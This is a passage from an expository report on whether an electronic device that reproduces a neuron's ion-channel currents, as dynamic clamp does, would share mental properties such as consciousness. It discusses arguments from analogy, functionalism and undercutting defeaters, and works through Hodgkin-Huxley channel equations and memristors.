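# Hardware parts and neuron parts: does doing the same electrical job mean having the same mental property?

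## The argument and the three claims it can support

Some arguments in the philosophy of mind start from the premise that a small part of a brain cell helps to produce a mind. They conclude that an electronic device that does the same electrical job has the same mental property, such as being conscious, feeling pain or seeing red. In the simplest case, the device takes over the job of a single potassium channel in one neuron.

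A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. A thin fatty membrane separates the salty fluid inside it from the fluid outside, and there is a voltage across it. Ion channels are protein pores in the membrane that open and close to let particular charged atoms (ions) through. Open sodium channels let positive charge in, which raises the voltage, and open potassium channels let positive charge out, which lowers it. When enough sodium channels open together, the voltage shoots up and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse is called an action potential, or spike. It travels along the cell to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects the next, mostly by releasing a chemical.

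Laboratories can do to whole populations of channels something close to what the thought experiment does to one potassium channel. The technique, dynamic clamp, measures a living neuron's voltage, calculates in real time the current that missing or extra channels would pass, and injects that current into the cell. Desai, Gray and Johnston (2017), in *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig*, built a version around a microcontroller for less than $100 that repeats this cycle roughly 100,000 times a second. Olah, Goettemoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Biophysical Kv3 channel alterations dampen excitability of cortical PV interneurons*, used a similar device on fast-firing neurons in slices of mouse cortex. They blocked the neurons' Kv3 channels, a family of very quick potassium channels, and the computed current restored the fast firing. *Inhibition of Post-Synaptic Kv7/KCNQ/M Channels Facilitates Long-Term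 Potentiation in the Hippocampus* describes a comparable result for a different potassium channel. After a drug had blocked that channel, dynamic clamp returned the cell's voltage and input resistance to their earlier values.

The technique does not restore everything about the channel. Danielewicz, Girier and colleagues (2026), in *Complex excitability and "flipping" of granule cells*, use it and caution that it mirrors the effects of additional channels without adding any to the membrane. Anyone who draws conclusions about the mind from the device has to treat that difference as unimportant.

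### The premises

Let M stand for some mental property. The argument then has this form:

1. The ion channel has, or contributes to, M.
2. The device plays the ion channel's electrical role.
3. Whatever plays that role has, or contributes to, M.
4. So the device has, or contributes to, M.

A component's electrical role is how its current depends on the present and past voltage across it, which equations can state exactly. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that the device and the channel are functionally equivalent, meaning that they respond alike to the same inputs, over a stated range of conditions and to a stated accuracy. The accuracy matters. When Olah and colleagues gave neurons a modest extra dose of simulated Kv3 conductance, firing hardly changed. When they gave the same dose but shifted the channels' half-opening voltage by 10 millivolts, the neurons fired less at low levels of stimulation.

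The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is included because it is the usual reason for believing premise 3. People know of a case, the ion channel, in which the electrical role and M go together, and they generalise from it. So the argument depends mainly on a step that is missing from the numbered form, from "this thing plays the role and has (or contributes to) M" to "anything that plays the role has (or contributes to) M".

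The choice of M also matters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) is about phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you scrape your knee or taste chocolate. Premise 3 may be easy to accept if M is remembering a telephone number, but much harder if M is the experience of tasting chocolate.

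### Three claims

The phrase "has, or contributes to" covers two conclusions, and people often have a third in mind when they talk about brains made of chips.

The inheritance claim is that the device itself has whatever mental property the ion channel has. This requires the ion channel to have a mental property, which is an odd thing to ascribe to a protein pore. Some writers come close to doing so. *Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and Others Debate Christof Koch*, published in Scientific American, includes the view that an inrush of positive ions is plausibly the "spark of sentience" in neurons and in single-celled organisms. Even on this view, the sentience belongs to the cell, and the ion flow triggers it.

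The contribution claim is that the device, when it replaces the ion channel, contributes the same thing to the whole system's mind as the channel did. This doesn't require either part to have mental properties of its own, just as a spark plug contributes to a car's fuel economy without having a fuel economy itself.

The whole-system claim is that a system built entirely of such devices and organised like a brain has the brain's mental properties. This would follow from a principle that the philosopher David Chalmers defends in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality. To specify a functional organisation, one lists components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on the system's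 inputs. The list leaves out the substrate, which is the material and physical processes that carry out the function. Silicon is the usual alternative to neurons, but *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of hardware for neural computing, covers a fluid-based design in which two ion-carrying channels, one modelled on sodium channels and one on potassium channels, together produce trains of spikes. Chalmers supports his principle with thought experiments in which chips gradually replace neurons, and he says they make it plausible but do not prove it.

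Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. In their dynamic clamp experiments, Olah and colleagues measured firing in slices of brain tissue and did not test any mental property. Their result is good evidence for premise 2 as applied to a population of channels, and for the modest claim that the device contributes to firing what the channels did. The contribution claim about M needs the further assumption that these channels affect the mind only through the neuron's electrical behaviour.

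Even if we grant that assumption, the inheritance claim does not follow, because properties do not pass automatically between a whole and its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an investigative team in its discussion of fallacies. The team may be excellent although some essential members do no research, and excellent researchers may make a poor team if they cannot work together. Likewise, a device could be indispensable to a mind without having any mental property.

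The whole-system claim does not follow either. After a device replaces one channel, every other channel in the brain is still a protein pore that passes ions. If M depended on something those pores do besides carrying current, the remaining pores could keep doing it, and replacing channels would make no noticeable difference until many more were gone.

One can also argue downwards, from the whole to the device. Chalmers's principle applies to mixed brains as well as to wholly artificial ones, so anyone who accepts it should also accept the contribution claim for any device that preserves the brain's organisation. The principle does not support the inheritance claim. In one of his variations, tiny people take over the neurons' jobs, and eventually a single person does all the work. Chalmers expects the system to have experiences, but adds that nobody should expect the person doing the work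 to have those experiences. The example also shows that a part with a mind need not contribute that mind to the whole. The tiny people presumably have feelings, but they contribute only signals to the larger system.

### What "the same role" can mean

The word "role" changes meaning between these claims, and an argument that shifts from one meaning to another can look better than it is. In premise 2, the role is electrical, meaning how much current flows at a given voltage. Philosophers who connect roles with minds usually mean something much broader. Functionalism is the view that causal roles define mental states, so what makes a state a pain is what causes it and what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something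 is wrong, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning.

No ion channel plays that role. A potassium channel produces no beliefs or desires, only a current that helps to shape a spike. A person who defends premise 2 with a dynamic clamp recording and premise 3 with functionalism about pain is using "role" in two different senses, so the premises do not combine to support the conclusion. The functionalist definition also ascribes the pain to the individual who is in the state, which is neither the channel nor the device. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) has a similar restriction. It identifies the mental state with whatever has the right function "in a suitable system", and a device on a laboratory bench is not in such a system.

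Functionalists also disagree about how a mental property relates to its role. For role functionalists, pain is the property of being in some state or other that plays the pain role, so creatures made of different materials can share it. Realizer functionalists identify pain with whatever physical state plays that role in a given kind of creature. If different physical states play the role in humans and in a machine, then on this view the two may not, strictly, have the same property. Premise 3 would then be in doubt even if the psychological roles matched completely.

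There is also disagreement about how fine the match must be. Chalmers wants a level of organisation fine enough to determine how a system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of whole neurons is probably enough. Ion channels lie below that level, so if he is right, a device could depart from its channel's electrical role without any effect on experience, provided the neuron as a whole still responded as before. Campero and colleagues separate three levels at which systems might have to match: their inputs and outputs, the procedure that connects them, and the physical structure that carries out the procedure. Two sorting programs can produce the same output for every list by quite different steps, so they match in inputs and outputs but not in procedure. Under integrated information theory, even the same procedure is not enough, because the theory ties consciousness to a system's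 physical cause-and-effect structure. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from the theory's proponents in which three small networks count to eight by moving through matching sequences of overall states. The theory assigns the networks different structures, and in one case no integration as a whole, because their units are connected differently. For anyone who holds that theory, knowing that a device does the same job doesn't settle whether M is present.

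### Definition or evidence

Even with the role fixed, premise 3 can be a definition or a generalisation from evidence, and these need different kinds of defence.

Read as a definition, it means that having M is just playing role R. This is reasonable for some properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of mouse traps and memory. Anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mouse trap, and if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything with that function counts as a memory. Given such a definition, the argument is valid, and a device that plays R has M. But someone who doubts that the device has M is doubting the definition, so the definition can't persuade them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that begging the question is a fallacy even though the reasoning is valid. A functionalist can reply that there are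 independent grounds for the definition, and there may be. In that case, those grounds support the conclusion, and the comparison with an ion channel adds nothing to them. The definition also has to exclude things that lack M, and a standing worry about functionalist definitions drawn from common sense is that they are loose enough for the economy of Bolivia to satisfy.

If premise 3 is read as a claim about evidence, it means that R is a sign of M. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a stance of this kind, called "computational analogy", which treats resemblance to human information processing as evidence of consciousness. The stance deliberately leaves open which resemblances matter and how much resemblance is enough. This reading does not assume the conclusion, but it no longer guarantees it either, because R can stop being evidence of M once we know more.

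Dynamic clamp provides an example. An experimenter who sees one of these mouse neurons firing at full speed has good reason to think that its Kv3 channels are working. She loses that reason when she learns that a microcontroller is injecting a Kv3-like current. She has not learned that the channels are blocked, since the device might be adding to the current from healthy ones. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater because it removes the support that a piece of evidence gave without showing the conclusion to be false. Someone who infers M from the electrical role is in a similar position. In every familiar case, the role occurs in a living cell, and an engineer who copies only the role separates the two. Whether this undercuts the inference depends on whether M depended on the role or on the living cell.

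### The questions that follow

On the evidence reading, the argument is an analogy, so this report starts with what makes an analogy strong or weak. To judge this analogy, we also need to know exactly what an ion channel does electrically and which devices do the same. The report then examines premise 1 and whether an ion channel has any mental property to pass on.

Defenders of premise 3 often appeal to multiple realisability, the thesis that different kinds of physical structure can produce the same kind of mental state. How much this thesis supports them depends largely on the physical details that the electrical role leaves out. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* presents the view that causes in the brain run through every scale at once, from ion channels to whole-brain activity, so a function can't be cleanly separated from the material that carries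 it out. If so, a channel's role may be hard to isolate. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that anyone who thinks the substrate matters must identify what it does that is relevant to consciousness, and that if another medium can do the same, the difference in substrate is not decisive.

The next question is what counts as playing a role, since a physical copy of a brain, a replay of its recorded activity and a digital simulation of it are very different things. The last question is how far one can get by replacing parts one at a time, from a single potassium channel to a brain with no neurons left.

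## What makes an argument from analogy strong

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form:

1. The source and the target share certain features, P.
2. The source has a further feature, Q.
3. So the target probably has Q too, or something like it.

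In the hardware argument, the source is an ion channel working in a neuron, and the target is the device. P is the electrical role, and Q is having, or contributing to, the mental property M.

Good and bad arguments share this form. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing whether synthetic compounds with a chemical structure like morphine's relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that only morphine had produced before. He guessed that it would also relieve pain as morphine does, and later tests on animals and people showed that it did. The philosopher Thomas Reid had made a weaker argument of this form a century and a half earlier. He reasoned that because other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons, they might well have inhabitants too.

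Counting similarities is an unreliable way to tell good arguments from bad ones, because properties have no natural count. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed something close to this method. He thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in any other, provided we know a good deal about both. But if a device passes the same current as a channel at a thousand different voltages, the person making the argument can count that as one similarity or a thousand.

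Many similarities are also irrelevant. For swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as" does for lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but it was more likely to have life then because freezing hinders life. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* makes the general point that when two things share many properties, this often gives no reason to think they share a particular further one, and the argument needs additional premises.

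### Links within each case

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse laid analogies out in two columns, one for each case. For the hardware argument the columns might look like this:

| The ion channel | The device |
|---|---|
| passes a current that depends on voltage in a certain way | passes a current that depends on voltage in the same way |
| helps the neuron to fire | helps the neuron to fire |
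| is a protein pore that lets ions through | is a circuit that supplies current from outside |
| contributes to M | contributes to M? |

Hesse's horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between columns. Her vertical relations are the connections, usually causal, between features within a column. Reid's argument has many horizontal similarities but no good vertical relation, because he gave no reason to think that having a moon or turning on an axis has much to do with the Earth's having life.

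The hardware argument has a similar weakness. A dynamic clamp experiment can make the match in the first row very close and confirm the second row, but it does not show how either row is connected to the last.

Hesse set three requirements for a good analogy in science. The two cases must resemble each other in observable ways, the features within each case must be causally related, and no one can have shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties or causal relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls all three too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning agreed with laboratory electricity in twelve other respects, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. His argument was persuasive even though he knew only of a strong correlation between those twelve features and an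 attraction to points, not a causal link.

In every familiar case, M goes together with both the electrical role and protein pores, so we can't tell from the correlation which of the two matters. A defender of the hardware argument therefore can't appeal to Franklin just because the electrical role and M go together.

Hesse also distinguished observable resemblance from formal analogy, in which two systems obey equations of the same form. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant (Ohm's law), and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant (Poiseuille's law). Formal analogies can support very reliable predictions. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flow in a system of pipes, because the same mathematics describes both. These predictions cover only the quantities in the equations,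 not other properties of the water, such as wetness. A device that plays a channel's electrical role is formally analogous to the channel, but the equations they share contain currents and voltages, not the mental property M.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, begins with the vertical relations and sets two requirements of his own. The first, which he calls prior association, is a clear connection between P and Q in the source. The second, potential for generalisation, is that there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. Suppose we have proved that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and we guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would have us list the ideas and assumptions used in the proof about rectangles and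 check whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions. His test ignores other differences between rectangles and boxes.

The analogy between a Kv3 channel and a microcontroller meets both requirements for firing, as Olah and colleagues' experiments showed. For M, it has trouble meeting even the first. Nobody has a good explanation of how firing neurons give rise to experience, so nobody can list the features the connection depends on. Passing ions through a pore might be one of them. Until we know, we can't say whether the microcontroller's lack of a pore matters.

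No general rule of reasoning will answer this question about neurons and minds. Bartha (2020) agrees with John Norton, another philosopher of science, that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema.

Adding a rule that P determines Q makes an argument from analogy deductively valid. Suppose that a used car's make, year, mileage, condition, colour and accident history together determine its value to a given buyer. Then two cars that agree on all of these are worth the same to that buyer, and we can infer the value of one from the value of the other. For hardware, the rule would be that a component's electrical role determines whether it contributes to M. If the ion channel contributes to M, then the device, which has the same electrical role, must do so as well. The conclusion now depends on the premise about the ion channel, whereas in the argument's original form it followed from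 premises 2 and 3 alone. But the rule itself needs a defence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that finding one is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy.

People use some analogies to show that a conclusion is probable and others to show only that it deserves investigation. Bartha's justification of analogical reasoning covers only the second use, and only for analogies with no known critical difference. The hardware argument does reasonably well by that standard. It gives us a reason to take seriously the idea that the device contributes to M, but this falls well short of a reason to believe it.

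### Minds other than one's own

Philosophers have long argued about a similar inference, from one's own mind to the minds of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes Mill's version, in which he concludes that other people have feelings for two reasons. They have bodies like his, and he knows that in his own case a body comes before feelings. They also behave as he does, and he knows that in his own case feelings cause the behaviour.

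The standard objection is that each of us has observed only one case. Philosophy Talk compares the argument to seeing a box of tissues on the front seat of one of two hundred cars on the freeway and inferring that the others have one too. The cars are alike in many ways, but the inference is still very weak.

Some philosophers reply that one case can be enough. A. J. Ayer pointed out that a single person observes mental states and behaviour together many times and in many settings. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson thought that the number of cases doesn't matter as long as one's own case establishes a link between mental states and behaviour. In science, too, a single careful experiment on a well-understood material can justify a general conclusion.

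Hyslop adds that we can assume like causes have like effects, but not that like effects have like causes, since another person's behaviour might have a purely physical cause. If states of my brain cause my feelings, then similar physical states in other people should cause similar feelings. This supports attributing similar feelings to other humans, whose neurons are much like mine. It is less help with a device that produces the same current by different physical means, so the step from "same current" to "same mental property" needs more than Hyslop's principle.

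Many philosophers prefer to argue for other minds by inference to the best explanation rather than by analogy. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons explain what they observe. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we should believe in other minds for the same reason. The rival explanations are that God controls other people like puppets, that I alone have mental states behind my behaviour, or that other people have mental states entirely unlike mine, and he found all of them implausible. This argument doesn't rely on a single case, and it can apply to animals whose behaviour is quite unlike ours. Chalmers, whose organisational principle came up earlier, thinks it's as good a solution as we are going to get.

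An experimenter can explain why the microcontroller passes a certain current by reading its program, and crediting the device with M explains nothing further about the current. Andrew Melnyk raised a related difficulty about people. He argued that behaviour justifies belief in another mind only when combined with what each of us knows from our own case. His account therefore combines analogy with explanation.

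### Two ways of using an explanation

In *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, the philosopher Andy Mckilliam asks what we should conclude about a system that behaves just like a conscious creature but works by profoundly different mechanisms. He tries to answer without first choosing a theory of consciousness. To do this, he has to assume that introspection is not wildly unreliable and that conscious and unconscious things really differ in nature, as living and non-living things do, even if the boundary is fuzzy.

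Mckilliam distinguishes two kinds of inference. One is explanatory abduction, in which we infer something because it would explain what we have observed. For example, you wake up, find the street wet, and conclude that it rained. Astronomers likewise inferred that Neptune existed because it would explain oddities in the orbit of Uranus.

In analogical abduction, what we infer doesn't explain anything we have observed. Suppose you bite a chilli, find it hot, and infer that the others on the same bush are hot too. Their heat doesn't explain why they grow on the same bush. Your inference is justified because you know that capsaicin makes chillies hot, and that chillies from one plant, grown in the same conditions, will contain similar amounts of it. Mckilliam calls this kind of shared origin a similarity-generating mechanism. If you learned that someone had grafted a different strain onto one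 side of the bush, you might no longer trust a chilli from one side as a guide to those on the other.

Mckilliam thinks that inferences about consciousness are mostly of the chilli kind. Another philosopher, Michael Tye, describes seeing a cyclist bleeding and groaning beside a bent bicycle, and inferring that she is in pain because pain best explains her behaviour. Tye distinguishes pain's causal role, which links injury to groaning, from the way pain feels. Mckilliam argues that the causal role is enough to explain the groans. He imagines an intelligent being with no experiences that studies humans from outside. It would have reason to credit us with beliefs, desires and plans, since these explain what we do, but it would gain nothing by supposing that any of these states feel like something. We suppose so because we know from our own case that some of them do, and we extend this to others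 who seem to be in the same states.

Tye himself sometimes takes the other side, holding that pains do what they do because of how they feel. Mckilliam concedes a possible exception, that experience might help explain why people are puzzled about experience. He also denies that his view implies experience has no effects, since experiences may turn out to be brain states, which do have effects.

We still have to work out which similarities are relevant. We can rule out some on grounds of simplicity. Mckilliam is 183 centimetres tall and was living in Melbourne when he wrote the paper, and he sees no reason to think that his consciousness depends on either fact. Experiments help with others. In masking, researchers present a stimulus so that the brain registers it but the person doesn't consciously perceive it. People then lose several abilities together, including combining information from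 different senses and quickly learning that a pattern has reversed. One plausible explanation is that a single kind of processing in the brain supports all these abilities and also feels like something. That processing would correspond to the shared plant in the chilli example. The evidence is open to dispute, because some researchers suspect that people are faintly conscious of masked stimuli but fail to report them.

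### What a shared role lets us infer

We often group things by what they do and ignore how they do it. To someone stranded on an island, a jet-ski and a hot-air balloon are both ways off it. Someone with a faulty natural pacemaker only cares that the artificial one keeps their heart beating. Such groups are useful, but we can infer little else about one member from another. Mckilliam says that we can learn very little about a natural pacemaker by studying artificial ones.

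We can still infer whatever the role itself requires. Anything that has served as money, such as cowry shells or wampum, must have been fairly durable and hard to get except through trade, or it would not have worked as money. Similarly, a device that plays the role of a very fast potassium channel must respond very fast. So we could infer M from the role if the role required M.

Mckilliam considers two ways to show that the cluster of abilities that goes with consciousness in humans requires experience, and he finds neither promising. The first is to reason from the concepts alone, as we do when we conclude that a triangle must have three sides. But it seems possible to conceive, without contradiction, of a being just like us in body and behaviour that has no experiences, even if no such being could exist. The second is empirical investigation, which would require finding out whether creatures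 with very different mechanisms are conscious. The only available method for that is an analogy whose reach is itself in question.

So the abilities are evidence of experience only to the extent that they show that the mechanism behind them is like ours. Mckilliam concludes that a profound difference in mechanism is an undercutting defeater. In his example, you borrow a car whose fuel gauge reads low, and you plan to stop for petrol until the owner tells you that the gauge has been stuck on empty for months. The tank might still be nearly empty, but the gauge is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, if an animal or machine had the whole cluster of abilities and masking switched them off together, that would be good evidence of consciousness. But if we then looked inside and found only one kind of processing, where humans have separate conscious and unconscious kinds, the evidence would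 lose its force, though the system might still be conscious.

Mckilliam writes about the behaviour of whole creatures, but the earlier dynamic clamp example suggests that his reasoning also applies to components. Learning that a microcontroller supplies the current matters only to someone who inferred M because such currents usually come from living tissue.

His claim that profound difference "severs" the link between behaviour and experience may be too strong. The owner of the car knows that the gauge is broken, but we don't know that the device's differences have anything to do with M. We are more like someone reading the gauge in an unfamiliar make of car, which may or may not work in the usual way. We should be less confident in the reading, and how much less depends on how likely the differences are to matter.

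### Which differences are profound

Two systems can differ profoundly in mechanism without differing in material. Mckilliam borrows a test from David Kaplan and Carl Craver, the model-to-mechanism-mapping criterion (3M). Under this criterion, a model describes a mechanism if its variables correspond, at least roughly, to parts, activities and properties of the real system. Two systems are at least minimally alike in mechanism if the same model fits both in this way.

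Mckilliam illustrates the test with mouse traps. His simple model has two parts, a detector that registers a mouse and a detainer that then holds it. A snap trap fits the model because its trigger is the detector and its spring-loaded bar is the detainer. Another trap that fits is a beer can skewered on a stick, covered in peanut butter and balanced over a bucket. The can is the detector, since it spins when a mouse climbs on and tips the mouse into the bucket, which is the detainer. A sheet of scented glue also catches mice, but it arguably has no part that detects them, so it does the same job by a different kind of mechanism.

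The test is already useful for studying animals. Fish have no structure with the same evolutionary origin as the human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. But the global workspace model, in which the brain makes conscious information available to many of its systems at once, fits the fish brain reasonably well. On Mckilliam's view, that is a reason to keep trusting fish behaviour as evidence of consciousness.

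A human brain with one potassium channel replaced would easily pass this test. No model of attention or memory has a variable for a single channel, so any model that fitted the brain before the replacement would still fit it afterwards. This supports the contribution claim, at least if such models capture what matters. It does not support the inheritance claim, because neither the channel nor the device that replaces it has any of the abilities that Mckilliam treats as evidence.

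The result also depends on the model we choose. The detector-and-detainer model groups snap traps with bucket traps, but a model that included the spring would separate them. Similarly, a model of the brain in terms of attention and memory could fit both neurons and chips, while one that included protein pores would fit only neurons. So we need a way to decide how much detail the model should include.

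Mckilliam suggests that we ask what best explains why the abilities associated with consciousness come and go together. If a model from cognitive psychology explains this best, cognitive mechanisms are the ones that matter and neural details may be inessential. If the best explanation has to mention neural details, those details probably matter too. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require us to explain experience itself first. Mckilliam leans towards the cognitive answer but leaves the question open, and he notes a complication: the number of abilities a model explains may vary with how fine-grained the model is.

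The hardware argument depends heavily on whether cognitive mechanisms or neural details matter for having a mental property. If cognitive mechanisms matter, a device could be a fairly crude copy of its channel without any loss. If neural details matter, we would need to know which ones. They might be electrical, in which case a good device would have them, or they might include the way living cells maintain themselves, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects may be important.

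### What better engineering can change

We can separate the uncertainty about the device from the uncertainty about the mind. Let c be our credence, or degree of belief, that playing the role is sufficient for M. Let f be the chance that the device matches the role in every respect that matters. The device then has M by way of the role with probability fc, if we treat the two questions as independent. Let s be the chance that M is present otherwise, for instance because M depends on something else that the device happens to have. The overall probability is

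P(M) = fc + (1 − fc)s.

The formula works for the inheritance, contribution or whole-system claim, so long as all three quantities refer to the same claim.

The numbers here are invented and only show how the formula behaves. Suppose that c is 0.5 and s is 0.05. With a mediocre device, for which f is 0.6, fc is 0.3 and P(M) is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.335. With a perfect device, f is 1 and P(M) rises to 0.525. Other values of c, with s still at 0.05, give the following results:

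| Credence that the role suffices (c) | P(M) with a mediocre device (f = 0.6) | P(M) with a perfect device (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.335 | 0.525 |
| 0.9 | 0.563 | 0.905 |

A more accurate dynamic clamp would raise f, moving us from the middle column to the right-hand one, but only evidence or argument about minds can change c and so move us down the rows. With these numbers, someone who is 90 per cent sure that the role suffices should be more confident in the mediocre device than someone who is 50 per cent sure should be in the perfect one.

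An undercutting defeater lowers c. If our only reason to think that the role suffices was that it accompanies M in living neurons, learning that the device works quite differently should lower c. Even if c fell to zero, P(M) would fall only to s, just as learning that the gauge is broken doesn't show that the tank is full.

We could try to raise c by describing the role more fully, to include a channel's chemical effects as well as its current. This would make it more plausible that anything playing the role has M, but the device would have more to match. If c rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and f fell from 1 to 0.3, P(M) would drop from 0.525 to about 0.31.

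## What an ion channel does electrically, and which devices do the same

How well a device can match an ion channel depends on what the channel does. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this mathematically for the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre wide enough to hold an electrode. They treated a patch of its membrane as an electric circuit. Neuroscientists have since written similar equations for many other channels, including those that dynamic clamp imitates.

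### The membrane as a circuit

The membrane is an insulator between two conducting fluids, so it stores charge as a capacitor does. Its capacitance, C, is the charge needed to change the voltage across it by one volt. A net current onto the membrane changes this voltage at a rate equal to the current divided by C.

Each type of channel appears in the circuit as a conductance in series with a battery. Conductance, the inverse of resistance, is the current that flows per volt. The battery represents the effect of the difference in ion concentration between the two sides of the membrane. A neuron contains much more potassium than the fluid around it, so potassium tends to diffuse out through open channels, which makes the inside more negative. At a certain voltage, E_K, the electrical pull on the ions balances this tendency and no net current flows. The current through open potassium channels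 is proportional to V − E_K, where V is the present membrane voltage. Sodium is more concentrated outside the cell, so its balance point, E_Na, is positive.

Gonzalez-Raya, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Quantized Single-Ion-Channel Hodgkin-Huxley Model for Quantum Neurons*, give the current-balance equation for the whole circuit:

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − E_K) + g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) + g_L(V − E_L)

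Here I is the current from an outside source, such as an electrode. All of it either charges the membrane (the first term) or leaves through the potassium channels, the sodium channels or a small constant leak. The constants g_K, g_Na and g_L are the maximum conductances of these three routes.

The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe the channels' gates. On the usual interpretation, a potassium channel has four identical gates and conducts only when all four are open. If each gate is open with probability n, independently of the others, all four are open with probability n⁴. A sodium channel has three m gates, which open when the voltage rises, and one h gate, which closes. The equation for n is

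dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, n approaches the value α/(α + β), and it covers about 63 per cent of the remaining distance in every interval of length 1/(α + β), the time constant.

A spike occurs because these gates open and close at different speeds. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the m gates open within a fraction of a millisecond, sodium enters, and the voltage rises sharply. The h gates then close and stop the sodium current, while the slower n gates open and potassium leaves. The n gates are also slow to close, so the voltage dips below its resting level, and for a short time the neuron barely responds to new input.

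### A worked example

For the squid axon, modellers commonly set g_K to 36 millisiemens per square centimetre (mS/cm²) and E_K to −77 millivolts (mV), with the resting voltage at −65 mV. With V in millivolts and the rates per millisecond, the standard formulas for the potassium gates are

α = 0.01(V + 55) / (1 − e^(−(V + 55)/10))

β = 0.125 e^(−(V + 65)/80)

Suppose an experimenter holds the membrane at −65 mV for a long time, then switches it to −20 mV and keeps it there. At −65 mV, α is 0.058 and β is 0.125, so n has settled at 0.058/0.183, or about 0.32. At −20 mV, α is 0.361 and β is 0.071, so n moves toward a new steady value of about 0.84, with a time constant of 1/0.432, or about 2.3 milliseconds. The table shows the potassium current during this change.

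| Time after the switch | n | Conductance (mS/cm²) | Current (µA/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| just before | 0.318 | 0.37 | 4.4 |
| just after | 0.318 | 0.37 | 21 |
| 1 ms | 0.499 | 2.2 | 127 |
| 2 ms | 0.617 | 5.2 | 298 |
| 5 ms | 0.776 | 13.0 | 742 |
| 10 ms | 0.828 | 16.9 | 966 |
| much later | 0.835 | 17.5 | 998 |

The current jumps from 4.4 to 21 at once, because V − E_K has grown from 12 to 57 mV. It then rises almost fiftyfold, to 998, while the voltage stays the same. Someone who knows only that the membrane is at −20 mV can't work out whether the current is 21 or 998. They also need to know n, which depends on the voltage over the previous few milliseconds. This dependence on the past is the channel's memory, in the engineer's sense. After ten milliseconds at a new voltage, the old one makes almost no difference.

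Without the delay, the potassium channels would open as quickly as the sodium channels. Their outward current would then oppose the inward sodium current from the start, and the spike would be smaller or fail.

The example also shows that a device could have the right starting point, end point and time constant and still fail to fill the role. After one millisecond, n has completed 35 per cent of its change but the conductance only 11 per cent, because the conductance depends on the fourth power of n. A device whose conductance followed n directly would turn on too early.

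### One channel and many

The simplest form of the hardware argument replaces a single potassium channel, but the equations above describe many channels together. *Efficient and Realistic Brain Simulation* (Landsmeer, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2025), a review of hardware for imitating neurons, explains that a channel in the Hodgkin-Huxley model represents a large population, and that variables such as n are statistical averages.

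A single channel is either open or shut, and it switches between the two at random moments. In the worked example, a potassium channel is open about 1 per cent of the time at −65 mV and, once n has settled, about 49 per cent of the time at −20 mV. If N channels open independently, each with probability p, the typical fluctuation in their total current, as a fraction of the average, is

√((1 − p)/(pN))

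At −20 mV this is roughly 100 per cent for one channel, 10 per cent for a hundred channels and 1 per cent for ten thousand. The smooth curve in the worked example appears only with large numbers of channels.

Two potassium channels side by side, at the same voltage, open at different moments. Functional equivalence can therefore require a device to open with the same probabilities as the channel it replaced, but not at exactly the moments that channel would have opened. A cruder device might pass a steady 49 per cent of the open channel's current at −20 mV, which would match the average but leave out the flicker. With thousands of other channels in the same membrane, the flicker of one would usually make very little difference to the voltage, though it could matter when the neuron is on the verge of firing.

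### The channel as a memristor

Engineers have a name for a circuit element whose resistance depends on the history of the voltage or current applied to it. The electrical engineer Leon Chua coined the term "memristor", from "memory" and "resistor", in 1971. Pershin and Di Ventra (2010), in *Memory effects in complex materials and nanoscale systems*, set out a general definition. For an element that voltage controls, it amounts to two equations:

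current = G(x, v) × v

dx/dt = f(x, v)

The first equation resembles Ohm's law, except that the conductance G depends on an internal state x. The second gives the rate at which x changes, as a function of x and the voltage v across the element.

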